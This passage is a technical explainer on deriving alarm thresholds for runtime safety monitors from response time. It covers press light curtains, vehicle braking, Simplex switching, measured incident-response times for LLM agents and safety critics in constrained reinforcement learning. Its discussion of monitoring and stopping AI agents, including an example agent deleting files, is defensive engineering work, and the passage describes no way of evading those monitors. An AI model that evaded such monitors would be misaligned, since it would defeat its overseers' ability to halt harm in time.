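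One version of the calibration makes a small correction for the size of the calibration set and keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible sets. With 199 safe examples and a 5% limit, the threshold must flag no more than nine of them. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small, chosen share of calibration sets. It requires a lower threshold and usually more data, but it suits cases where exceeding the limit would have serious consequences.

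On mathematics problems, the fixed thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Monitors based on sequential tests caught more of them, but much later. The quality of the verifier also mattered a great deal. With a 30% limit on false alarms, monitors using a dedicated verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions from one model, while those using that model's own word probabilities caught about half.

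This calibration is based on false alarms and doesn't constrain the delay. A designer with a fixed response time can also measure the time between each alarm and the harm on past unsafe runs, and check how often it was too short for the rest of the monitor's response. An alarm halfway through an output may leave plenty of time if the harm comes when a user acts on the final answer, but none if the dangerous passage is in the first paragraph.

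### When forecasting gives an earlier alarm

A monitor can also save time by forecasting a dangerous reading instead of waiting for it. Mahmood and Tran (2026), in *React or Predict?*, work out when this helps for a sensor that sends alarms over an unreliable wireless link. They analyze stable linear systems, in which a quantity tends to drift back to its normal level after random disturbances push it away.

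Forecasting adds nothing if the best forecast of the quantity is always its current value multiplied by a fixed nonnegative number, which is below 1 because the system is stable. For example, if a temperature excess shrinks by a tenth at each step, the forecast is always closer to normal than the current reading, so it gives no earlier reason for an alarm. Otherwise, forecasting can help in at least some situations. For example, a vibrating beam may be near its resting position but moving fast enough that a forecast based on its speed shows it will soon swing past the limit.

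In the simulations, an alarm came before 1.3% of threshold crossings in a system of the first kind, whether the forecast covered one step or five. In an oscillating system, forecasting five steps ahead instead of one raised the share from 35% to 52%. But another system that passed the mathematical test stayed at 1.9%, because its disturbances died away too quickly for a forecast to help much. Even the best result left almost half the crossings without advance warning, and an alarm one step before the crossing counted as a success, although a real response might need ten steps.

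An early alarm also gives the sensor more chances to get its message through. If each attempt independently fails 20% of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time. But real failures often come in runs, for example while a vehicle blocks the signal. On a poor link, looking five steps ahead was 1.87 times as successful as looking one step ahead when failures came in runs, and 1.99 times as successful when they were independent. The difference is small, but the simulated blockages lasted only about one and a half steps on average, and a ten-step blockage would block all five attempts.

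A monitor can react and forecast at the same time. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that judges a robot's current camera image with a predictor that estimates the risk after the robot's next planned movements, and either can raise the alarm. For one robot policy in simulation, the first alarm in failed runs came on average 45% of the way through with the detector alone, 41% with the predictor alone and 33% with both, counting missed failures as 100%. Combining them did not reduce accuracy, which also took false alarms into account. These percentages cannot be used as lead times because they do not measure the time between the alarm and the point at which the failure became irreversible.

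### Measured times for software agents

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) measured several parts of the response for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 language model. After an agent completes a step, their system uses rules written in plain language to check whether the step caused an incident. If it did, the system has the agent contain the damage and, where possible, undo it. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future, a stage they call eradication.

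The tests covered an agent that writes and runs code, one that acts in a simulated household, and one that uses a web browser. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Agent | Agent's own execution | Check | Response | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Household | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

The check and response together take 17.4 seconds for the code agent, 30.8 for the household agent and 37.7 for the browser agent. Since a check begins only after a step has finished, H also includes the time left in the step when the harm begins. Code tasks often take only one or two steps, and if the harm begins at the start of a single ten-second step, H is nearly 28 seconds.

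At 468 files per second, the agent would delete about 8,100 files in 17.4 seconds, more than the 5,000 the developer could tolerate losing. If the whole cleanup had been a single step, the check would have started only after all 103 seconds of deletions. Many incidents with the code agent, including file deletions, were irreversible, so Xiao and colleagues looked mainly at whether the new rule would prevent a repeat of those incidents.

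Eradication does not belong in H for the current incident, because the damage is already contained. It does matter if other copies of the agent are working on similar tasks, because they can make the same mistake until the new rule is ready, which for the code agent is nearly a minute later.

The system detected over 90% of incidents and raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of those 35. Checking increased the time for safe household tasks from 27.4 seconds to 39.6, and for safe browser tasks from 64.8 to 90.6. Xiao and colleagues suggest screening steps with simple rules first, so that the slow check runs only on suspicious ones, or running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent.

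These timings assume that the agent under suspicion cooperates, because it performs both the check and the repair, so they should be applied to an external monitor with care. An external monitor that could stop the agent might be faster, since it would not have to repair anything before H ended. The table also gives only one figure per agent and stage, but a threshold depends on the slow cases.

### Worst case or high percentile

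An engineer can base H on a proven worst case or on a high percentile of measured times. Proving a worst case requires a limit on every part of the response, which designers can often impose. A deadline limits decision time. If a program or person gives no verdict within two seconds, for example, the system stops by default. A regular "all clear" signal limits communication delay. If the controlled system receives no signal for one second, it stops itself, so a broken link can't delay the stop indefinitely.

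Evidence gathering has no maximum duration, because an unlucky series of readings can always delay the result of a statistical test. The remedy is a second alarm that fires as soon as a single reading reaches a fixed level, regardless of the test. In the deleted-files example, the slowest response takes six seconds without the four seconds of evidence gathering, and 2,808 files are lost in that time. The program can keep testing until about 2,190 files are gone, but must then stop the process whatever the test result.

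A percentile is easier to obtain but leaves some responses too slow. Suppose H is the 99th percentile and a fleet of robots has 50 incidents a year that need the full margin. If the delays are independent, the chance of at least one late response in a year is 39%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require setting H at about the 99.98th percentile.

Adding up percentiles for the separate parts does not give the same percentile for the total. If each of the six parts stays within its 99th percentile 99% of the time, all six do so together at least 94% of the time, and an engineer cannot guarantee more without knowing how the delays are related. Timing the response from end to end avoids this problem.

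High percentiles also take a lot of testing to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses exceed H, an engineer needs about 300 realistic trials with none late. For 0.02%, the number is about 15,000. That many trials may be feasible for a program that stops a process on a test machine, but they are hardly feasible for a robot arm that has to brake from full speed each time.

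How much a late response matters depends on what happens after the limit is passed. If one response in a hundred takes 12 seconds instead of 10, the developer loses about 940 more files when that happens, and might accept that risk to avoid needless stops. But if a robot would hit a person at the limit, the monitor needs a proven maximum response time, or the robot must move slowly enough that the extra two seconds do no harm.

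## Stopping distances and recoverable states in physical systems

A braking vehicle keeps moving toward the obstacle, but more and more slowly. The constant-rate formula ignores this, so it demands more room than the vehicle needs. An exact calculation splits the response into the delay before the brakes act, H₀, and the braking itself. At speed v and with a steady deceleration b, the vehicle stops within

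vH₀ + v²/(2b)

The first term is travel at full speed. The second comes from braking for v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2.

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 40 m. A one-second delay before braking increases the stopping distance to 60 m, and a two-second delay increases it to 80 m. The vehicle isn't safe until it stops, so with the one-second delay the full response time H is five seconds, including four seconds of braking. The constant-rate formula would then require 100 m.

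| Speed | Braking alone | With a one-second delay | With a two-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m | 80 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 120 m | 150 m |

The delay makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at low speed. A one-second delay accounts for half of the 20 m needed to stop from 10 m/s, but only a quarter of the 120 m needed from 30 m/s, where the quality of the brakes matters more. If a wet road cuts the deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², braking from 20 m/s takes 50 m instead of 40 m, which adds as much distance as another half-second of delay.

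Suppose the alarm sounds 60 m from an obstacle, but the delay turns out to be two seconds. The vehicle then has 20 m left when it begins to brake and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If the sensors can't see further than 60 m, solving the formula for v gives the speed limit

v = √(b²H₀² + 2bD) − bH₀

where D is the available distance. For 60 m and a two-second delay, the highest safe speed is about 16.5 m/s.

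### Rules for machines, robots and vehicles

Factories often protect a press with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a hand breaks one of them. The curtain has to be far enough away that the press stops before the hand arrives. The current rules are in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives its formula as

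S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which the body or a part of it approaches, and T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. DDS allows for how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it detects them, and Z is for any further allowances. K × T is the ρH of the threshold inequality, with the person as the moving quantity. S must be at least 100 mm, however fast the machine stops.

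If a hand approaches at 2,000 mm/s, one of the values in the standard, and the curtain reacts in 0.03 seconds and the press stops 0.17 seconds later, the hand can travel 400 mm before the press stops. With 70 mm for the two allowances (an invented figure), the curtain must be at least 470 mm from the press. If worn brakes later add 0.1 seconds, the required distance rises to 670 mm, and a curtain installed at 470 mm is 200 mm too close.

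The danger point can also move relative to the person after the safeguard has tripped, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* notes that the calculation must now include this change in position. The summary from ISS (2024), Serbia's standards institute, lists ejected material and breaking or falling parts as hazards the formula does not cover. Their speed does not depend on how fast a person approaches.

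A robot can work among people without a fixed guard if it uses speed and separation monitoring, in which the control system tracks the distance to people and stops the robot before they get too close. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the requirements for this method have moved from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2, whose current edition is ISO's *Robotics* (2025). The minimum gap, called the protective separation distance, is the sum of how far the person can walk before the robot stops, how far the robot travels before it starts braking, its braking distance, and allowances for reach and measurement error.

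Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s toward a robot arm moving toward them at 1 m/s. The arm begins to brake after 0.1 seconds, then takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to stop. In that half-second, the person covers 0.8 m and the arm 0.3 m. With 0.2 m of allowances, the protective separation is 1.3 m. Each extra 0.1 seconds of delay before braking adds 0.26 m, because both keep moving. Halving the arm's speed reduces the separation to 0.78 m if its deceleration stays the same. The threshold can therefore change from moment to moment, and a robot that slows down early can let people come closer before it has to stop.

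For cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defines a minimum following distance. It assumes that the car behind may accelerate at up to a during its delay and then brakes at b_r or harder, while the car in front brakes at up to b_f. If their speeds are v_r and v_f, the distance is

d_min = v_r·H₀ + ½aH₀² + (v_r + aH₀)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

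or zero if the result is negative. According to Mobileye's *RSS Explained*, an automated vehicle brakes as soon as the gap falls below d_min and continues until it has restored a safe distance. The formula thus gives an alarm threshold that already includes the response time.

In this example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b_r = 5 and b_f = 8 m/s². With a one-second delay, the car behind needs 69.4 m to stop and the car in front needs 25 m, so the gap must be at least 44.4 m. With a two-second delay, the gap must be at least 76.6 m. The extra second adds 32.2 m, much more than the 20 m the car behind would cover at its original speed, because that car may keep accelerating and then has to brake from a higher speed.

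The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the car behind can brake at only 3 m/s² on a slippery road, the one-second distance grows from 44.4 m to 76.7 m. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) warn that allowing for the worst case can restrict such a vehicle much more, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible. They single out conditions that change during the manoeuvre, such as a patch of ice halfway through a hard stop.

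RSS also compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) points out that this comparison fails when the rear car can brake harder than the front one. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The front car stops after 50 m and the rear car after 45 m, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by 4 m during the first two seconds, before it has slowed to the front car's speed. If the cars start less than 4 m apart, they collide before stopping, even though the formula treats the gap as safe.

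### Recoverable states and the Simplex architecture

A system must be able to stay within the harm limit until it is safe, and its distance from that limit doesn't alone determine whether it can. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the safety constraint because it hasn't hit the wall, but a collision is inevitable. Braking at 5 m/s², it would have needed about 200 m to stop.

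A *recoverable state* is one from which a backup action can still keep the system safe. If a car moving toward a wall at speed v can brake without delay at deceleration b, its state is recoverable when its distance to the wall is more than v²/(2b). The set of recoverable states depends on the backup action, so better brakes enlarge it even though the wall and the harm limit stay the same.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 fighter. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio to recover, but the student couldn't respond. An automatic backup system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the danger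 in time, but he could only give orders that the student had to carry out.

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed, builds such a handover into a control system. An advanced controller, which may be a learned policy that nobody can verify, normally runs the system. A simpler baseline controller is proven to keep the system safe starting from any state in its recoverable set. A decision module monitors the state and switches to the baseline controller when necessary. Engineers have to verify only the baseline controller and the decision module, and they can replace the advanced controller without redoing that work.

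The decision module must switch to the baseline controller while the state is still recoverable. If it checks at intervals and waits until the state has left the recoverable set, it may switch too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) therefore shrinks the set by the greatest change possible in one control period, calculated as the largest rate of change times the time step. The module switches as soon as the state is outside this smaller set.

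For a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, let the spare distance be its distance from the wall minus the 40 m it needs to brake. If the advanced controller accelerates at 2 m/s², the spare distance shrinks by 28 m per second: 20 m from the car's movement and 8 m from the growing braking distance. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the module must switch when the spare distance falls below 2.8 m, which is 42.8 m from the wall. (The exact loss over the step is 2.81 m, since the car speeds up during it. A strict bound uses the highest rate at any point in the step.)

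A baseline controller that moves quickly toward safer states needs a smaller margin, so the advanced controller can stay in charge for longer. Mehmood and colleagues design their baseline controller with this in mind. They return control to the advanced controller only when the margin is large enough for several time steps. If ten steps were required, the car would need 28 m of spare distance at 20 m/s before the advanced controller could take over again, and the module could not switch again for at least a second after that.

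*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2025) uses a minimum waiting time instead. Its delivery robot drives at up to 1 m/s on a pavement about 2 m wide and must stay within 1 m of its path. The decision module predicts the robot's state one step ahead under the learned controller and switches to a backup controller if the predicted state is outside the safe region. It must then wait for the backup to stabilise the robot before switching back, because rapid switching between two controllers can destabilise a system even if each is stable by itself. Stability doesn't guarantee safety, since a robot may hit an obstacle before it settles back onto its path.

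### Computing the recoverable set

For a car approaching a wall, one line of algebra gives the recoverable set. More complicated systems need *reachability analysis*, which calculates the states a system can reach. One version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the harmful states. On a grid of distances and speeds, a program first marks every cell in which the car has hit the wall. It then marks each cell from which even the best control leads to a marked cell within one time step, and repeats this until a round adds no new marks. For example, a car 2 m from the wall at 5 m/s would hit it after about 0.55 seconds of full braking, so with steps of 0.1 seconds the program marks that car's cell in the sixth round.

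The unmarked cells form the *viability kernel*, the largest set of states from which some permitted control can keep the system safe. If the program considers only the actions a particular backup would take, it finds the recoverable set for that backup, which may be smaller.

The amount of computation grows quickly as variables are added. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 cells for distance and speed, but 10²⁴ for a drone described by 12 variables for its position, orientation and motion. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method gives an exact answer but needs a model that is trustworthy everywhere and offline computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

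Another approach works forward in time and encloses all the states the system might reach in a simple shape, such as a box. The box has to err on the large side, and the excess accumulates. If the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees, a new upright box around it needs sides 1.41 times as long. Ten such turns, each with a new box, make the sides 32 times too long. The monitor would then raise false alarms and switch much too early.

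*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by dividing the states into smaller regions and using curved shapes. Such tight calculations usually take too long to run while a robot is moving, so most of the calculation is done in advance and the robot only looks up which region applies. The decision module takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, still under a tenth of the control period.

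When the full set is too hard to calculate, a monitor can simulate the backup from the current state and check that the system stays safe. Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit method. It avoids building the full set in advance but adds the simulation time to every check.

### When the switch takes time

The 42.8 m in the car example assumes that the baseline controller has full braking power as soon as it takes over. If the brakes need one second to act and the car can keep accelerating during that second, it needs 69.4 m. If the threshold crossing is also detected 0.1 seconds late, the distance rises to 72.5 m. The monitor therefore has to evaluate the state the car will be in when the switch is complete, since the current state may look recoverable but the car may be past recovery a second later.

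Berrueta and colleagues put this into practice on a full-size autonomous racing car. Its normal mode follows an aggressive line through the corners, for which they have no safety proof, and its recovery mode follows a more cautious line. The recovery mode has a property called contraction, which means that trajectories starting near its reference line move closer to it at a guaranteed exponential rate. The recovery tube is the region around that line where this holds and the car stays on the track. Model errors and disturbances can push the car outward, but it stays in the tube if the recovery mode pulls it back at least as strongly at the tube's edge.

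The monitor measures the car's deviation by its recovery energy V, which combines the car's sideways distance from the cautious line with the rate at which that distance changes. The tube contains all states with V up to a limit E_max of 0.5. The car can therefore be up to 1.41 m from the line if that distance isn't changing, or move sideways at up to 0.82 m/s if it is on the line.

The recovery planner and its controller need time to take over, which Berrueta and colleagues model as a switch lasting λ = 0.5 seconds. They require V to be within the limit when the switch ends. To check this, the monitor takes the forecast for the aggressive mode and corrects it for the effect of the switch. Let G be the rate of change of V under the recovery mode minus its rate under the aggressive mode. Starting the switch λ seconds earlier changes the final energy by about λG, so the condition is

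V ≤ E_max − λG

If recovery at first makes things worse, with G at 0.2 per second, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4. If recovery helps at once, G is negative and the threshold rises above 0.5. A second check ensures that the car switches out of aggressive mode before it leaves the original tube.

The correction is approximate and becomes less accurate as the switch takes longer. It also treats the recovery mode as effective throughout the half-second. If the mode had no effect until the end, the forecast energy itself would have to be within 0.5 at that point, and the switch would have to start at least half a second before the car left the tube.

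Berrueta and colleagues tested the system in the rain at up to 20 m/s, a speed at which the car travels 10 m during a switch. The monitor forecast the next five seconds about ten times a second. In one corner, it predicted a threshold violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds ahead, which left 0.93 seconds between the switch and the predicted violation. To avoid reacting to momentary errors, it acted only on violations that recurred in successive forecasts. The time spent waiting for a violation to recur should also count as part of the response time.

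All eight recoveries in the 30-minute run succeeded. A combined measure of the sideways distance and its rate of change was between 0.25 and 0.80 before the switch and below 0.09 afterwards. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31% at 95% confidence, so the case for the method depends mainly on the proof and on whether its assumptions hold on a wet track. The test also had no comparison run without switching, so it is unclear how many of the eight corners would have ended badly.

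In 20 simulated trials, a drone flew past an obstacle of uncertain size. It avoided every collision both when it switched to a recovery mode and when a filter continuously blended normal and backup commands. Switching got the drone to the goal in 22.5% less time, but the filter kept a larger minimum clearance, at 0.23 m against 0.15 m. In seven of the switching trials, the drone reached the edge of its tube before the planned switch, and switching there still prevented a collision. The planned time was therefore sometimes too late, and those trials succeeded because the monitor also checked the drone's actual state.

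### Braking at the alarm in simulated traffic

Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, tested whether alarms came early enough for braking. They simulated a one-tenth-scale car crossing the paths of six others. At every step, the car's controller searches for the manoeuvre that takes the least effort while keeping a set distance from each of the other cars. The calculation also gives the effort that each of these safety constraints adds. The *dual stress* is a weighted sum of these amounts over the planned manoeuvre. It rises when escape becomes difficult, even if the distance stays the same. In paired tests with another car cutting in, dual stress stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was free and reached about 14 when that lane was blocked.

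For comparison, they used 15 conventional detectors based on quantities such as predicted clearance and time to collision. They tuned each detector on separate scenarios to at most 10% false alarms. An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent contact. At that moment, a car whose only backup is its brakes reaches the edge of its recoverable set.

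Of 2,000 test scenarios, 316 ended in a collision, and in 309 of these the car had time to brake after the scenario started. Dual stress gave a timely alarm in 213 of those 309 (69%), and at least one conventional detector did so in 146 (47%). In 85 collisions, only dual stress gave a timely alarm. Chahine and colleagues re-ran those 85 scenarios with full braking from the alarm onward, and the car avoided the collision in 82.

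The experiment had no matched control in which the car braked just as hard at times without an alarm, so it shows that braking at the selected alarms usually works, but not how much the alarms helped in choosing when to brake. A high success rate was also likely from the start, because every selected alarm came before the calculated braking deadline. The three failures may be more informative for setting a threshold, since they suggest that 0.1 seconds of lead time was sometimes too little or that the calculated deadline was sometimes wrong. Chahine and colleagues haven't yet examined these failures individually.

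The better signal depends on how much time the monitor needs to respond. Dual stress covered more collisions when the required lead time was below about 0.45 seconds. The two methods were level at around 0.5 seconds, and the conventional detectors did better at longer lead times. In a scripted junction test, when a car crossed at more than about 2 m/s, dual stress gave no advance warning, while the conventional detectors gave about four seconds. A monitor that needs a full second to stop the car would therefore gain little from dual stress alone, despite its higher overall score.

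Further tests delayed every sensor measurement by 50 or 100 milliseconds, with all thresholds unchanged. The table shows how this affected collisions in which there was still time to brake.

| Sensor delay | Collisions with time to brake | Timely alarm from dual stress only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |
| 50 ms | 578 | 147 | 25.4% |
| 100 ms | 969 | 192 | 19.8% |

An extra tenth of a second of delay more than tripled the number of these collisions. At its nominal speed of 3 m/s, the car travels 0.3 m in that time, half of the 0.6 m that the controller tries to keep from other cars, and the other cars move as well. Dual stress also lost some of its advantage. Only the conventional detectors were in time in 169 collisions with the longer delay, compared with 18 without a delay.

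Chahine and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed to test how robust the alarms were. The results therefore don't show how many collisions a recalculated margin would have prevented. An engineer who knew about the 100-millisecond delay would add at least 0.3 m to the distance for the car's own movement, plus whatever the other cars could cover in the same time.

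## Setting the limit in constrained reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, the limit often applies to a running total of cost instead of a distance. A monitor can halt a job when the total reaches a threshold, and the monitor's response time determines that threshold.

### A budget for accumulated cost

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a cost of 1 for every step in which its brush presses against a painted wall, and 250 such steps in one job wear through the paint. If the monitor needs 20 steps to halt the robot, the total can rise by 20 in the meantime, so the alarm must sound by the time it reaches 230. For a harmful total h, a cost of at most c per step and a halt that takes H steps, the threshold is

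τ ≤ h − cH

This is the threshold inequality with c as the rate bound and no measurement error.

Wachi and colleagues assume that each step costs between 0 and 1, so c is 1 and doesn't need to be measured. But the harm may grow faster than the cost signal. If the robot can press five times as hard and still receive a cost of 1, the paint may wear through after 50 steps. If the cost instead measures the wear itself, at up to 5 units per step, the threshold drops to 150. If ordinary jobs cause up to 40 units of wear, the monitor has to respond in under 42 steps, compared with under 210 when each step adds at most 1.

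The monitor should also use undiscounted costs, because discounting shrinks late costs. With γ = 0.99, 250 consecutive steps against the wall add about 92 to the discounted total if they start at step 0, but only about 12 if they start at step 200. A robot could therefore ruin a wall late in the job and stay well within a discounted limit of 25.

### Average cost and single jobs

The constraint limit d caps only the average cost, and Markov's inequality shows how many ruined walls that average can hide. If a share p of jobs cost at least h, and no job has a negative cost, the average is at least ph. Keeping the average within d therefore guarantees only that

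P(cost ≥ h) ≤ d/h

With d = 25 and h = 250, up to one job in ten can be harmful. No tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the costs, because nine jobs with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 250 average exactly 25. Lowering the bound to one job in 1,000 would require d = 0.25.

With an external monitor, d doesn't have to prevent every harmful job by itself. It has to make alarms rare enough that the monitor's own failures are tolerable. By the same inequality, at most a share d/τ of jobs reach the alarm threshold. If the monitor responds too late to a share q of alarms, at most qd/τ of jobs end in harm. Keeping that share within p requires

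d ≤ p(h − cH)/q

Suppose the designer accepts one ruined wall in 10,000 jobs, and the monitor is late for 1% of alarms. With a 20-step response, the limit d can be at most 2.3. With a 100-step response, the alarm threshold falls to 150 and the maximum d falls to 1.5. Without a monitor, d could be at most 0.025. The 1% figure must come from tests under realistic incident conditions.

The formula assumes that the trained policy stays within the limit d. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that constrained policy optimisation, the most common approach, does not formally guarantee this. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, which set a limit of 5, two of the five algorithms finished one simple navigation task with average costs of 11.6 and 19.6. An engineer therefore has to measure the average cost after training, which is difficult when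 high-cost jobs are rare. If 100 test jobs all have zero cost, up to about 3% of jobs could still have a cost of 250 each (at 95% confidence), so the true average could be as high as about 7.4.

A designer can get closer to protecting each job by limiting the average cost of a fixed share of the worst jobs, such as the worst tenth. This average is called conditional value at risk. If the worst tenth of jobs have an average cost of at most 25, no more than 1% of all jobs can have a cost of 250 or more. The average over the worst jobs can exceed a limit even when the average over all jobs meets it. On another of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, one algorithm's policies met the limit of 5 with an overall average of 4.94, but the worst half of their runs averaged 6.35.

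Wachi and colleagues also describe a limit on each run's total cost that must hold with probability 1. The designer can set this limit directly at h − cH, so that if the policy exceeds it, the monitor still has time to halt the robot.

### Unbroken runs of unsafe steps

Suppose the monitor needs five steps to pull the cleaning robot off the wall, then hands control back. In one job, the brush touches the wall 20 times, for one step each, with long gaps in between. In another, it touches the wall for 20 steps in a row. Both jobs have a total cost of 20. The monitor prevents none of the scattered contacts, because each is over before it can respond. It ends the long contact after five steps and prevents the other 15.

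If every step of contact leaves a scratch, the scattered job is now worse, with 20 scratches against five. But if the danger is that the brush motor overheats after more than ten steps in a row, the scattered contacts are harmless. A streak of unsafe steps grows by one per step, so with a limit of ten steps and a response that takes five, the alarm can go off as late as the fifth step in a row, and single-step contacts never trigger it.

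Eckel and colleagues base a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC) on the share of each trajectory taken up by its longest run of consecutive cost steps. They take the highest share in each batch of trajectories, then average over the batches, separately for each third of training. Their reported figures average only the highest tenth of the values.

On one navigation task, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience reduced its EMCC from 0.46 in the first third of training to 0.22 in the last. An algorithm that reuses old experience went from 0.62 to 0.43. Yet the second algorithm had the lower average cost after training (3.3 against 9.4) and took slightly fewer unsafe steps during it, so someone choosing by cost alone would pick the algorithm with the longer violations.

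To compare these figures with a response time, an engineer has to convert them back into steps. Episodes in this task last at most 50 steps, so an EMCC of 0.22 corresponds to a streak of up to 11 steps. In a job of 1,000 steps, the same figure would mean 220. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) directly cap the number of consecutive collision steps when they judge simulated robots. They also count a run as unsafe if a single collision goes too deep or the collisions add up to too much.

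A streak counter can miss a dangerous pattern because it resets after one safe step. If the brush touches the wall on every other step, the longest streak is one, but the motor has little time to cool. The monitor could instead keep a total that rises by 1 for each unsafe step and falls by 0.25 for each safe one, without dropping below zero. If the alarm is set at 5, it would still go off on the fifth step of unbroken contact, and on the seventh contact of the alternating pattern. Contacts 20 steps apart would never set it off. The rate of decline should match how quickly the motor cools.

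### How a safety critic combines probability and time

These counters rise only once the system has taken an unsafe step. A safety critic estimates future risk, so it can raise an alarm before the first unsafe step. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) hands control to a separate recovery policy when the critic's score for a proposed action exceeds a threshold. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) discards such actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. If every proposed action exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest score.

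Both papers treat a violation as the end of the episode. If T is the number of steps until the violation, the score is

Q = E[γᵀ]

where a run without a violation counts as zero. The critic learns this from single steps. If the current state is a violation, the score should be 1. Otherwise it should be γ times the expected score at the next step. Training therefore passes the warning of a failure back one step at a time, and it gets weaker by a factor of γ at each step.

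The score combines how likely a violation is with how soon it will come. With γ = 0.95, a violation that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a score of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, the same as an immediate violation with a probability of 0.36. A monitor that needs 20 steps to respond can just prevent the first violation but has no time to prevent the second. The score equals the true probability of a violation only if each step also carries a 5% chance that the job ends harmlessly.

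A threshold on the score therefore sets a warning time as well as a level of risk. Srinivasan and colleagues use a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1 by default. With these settings, the score exceeds the threshold when a violation that is certain to happen is at most six steps away, or when one with a 50% chance is at most four steps away. Six steps take 0.6 seconds at ten decisions per second, but only 0.12 seconds at 50, which is too short for most of the responses described so far.

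In one experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, an agent could reach its goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round. It took the bridge when the threshold was 0.2 and the longer route when it was 0.05. The researchers present the threshold as a way to choose how much risk the agent takes. But at the discount factor of 0.65 they list for this task, the lower threshold also flags an inevitable fall six steps ahead instead of three, so earlier warnings may explain part of the change in route.

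Setting γ to 1 turns the score into the probability of ever violating the constraint, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note. The score then contains no information about when a violation would happen, because a violation 1,000 steps away counts as much as one in the next step. When the researchers mapped their critic's scores across several navigation tasks, they also found that setting γ too high spread the risk so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

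### Deriving the critic threshold from the response time

What a monitor needs to know is the chance of a violation before its response is complete, P(T ≤ H). Whenever T is at most H, γᵀ is at least γᴴ. Markov's inequality then gives

P(T ≤ H) ≤ E[γᵀ] / γᴴ

To keep this chance within δ, the score must stay at or below

δγᴴ

With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and H = 20, the threshold is about 0.018. A designer who mistook the score for a probability and set the threshold at 0.05 could guarantee only that the chance stays below 14%. With a 50-step response, the threshold would have to be about 0.004.

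This rule is cautious because a distant violation can also push the score over the threshold. At a threshold of 0.018, a violation that is certain to happen sets off the alarm up to 78 steps ahead, although the monitor needs only 20. The table shows how the discount affects this for δ = 0.05 and H = 20.

| Discount γ | Critic threshold | Earliest alarm for a certain violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00004 | 28 steps ahead |
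| 0.90 | 0.006 | 48 steps ahead |
| 0.95 | 0.018 | 78 steps ahead |
| 0.99 | 0.041 | 318 steps ahead |

A low discount avoids very early alarms but requires the critic to distinguish scores close to zero. Srinivasan and colleagues' default of 0.7 would need a threshold of 0.00004, which is probably too small for a learned function to resolve accurately. A high discount gives a more workable threshold, but the monitor may stop jobs hundreds of steps before it has to. For a 20-step response, a discount between 0.9 and 0.95 looks like a reasonable compromise.

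The system has to check the score at every step, because a limit on the starting score alone barely restricts what happens later. With γ = 0.95, a violation certain to happen at step 100 has a starting score of only 0.006. Thananjeyan and colleagues state their constraint for the first state and action, but their system applies the threshold to every action the policy proposes.

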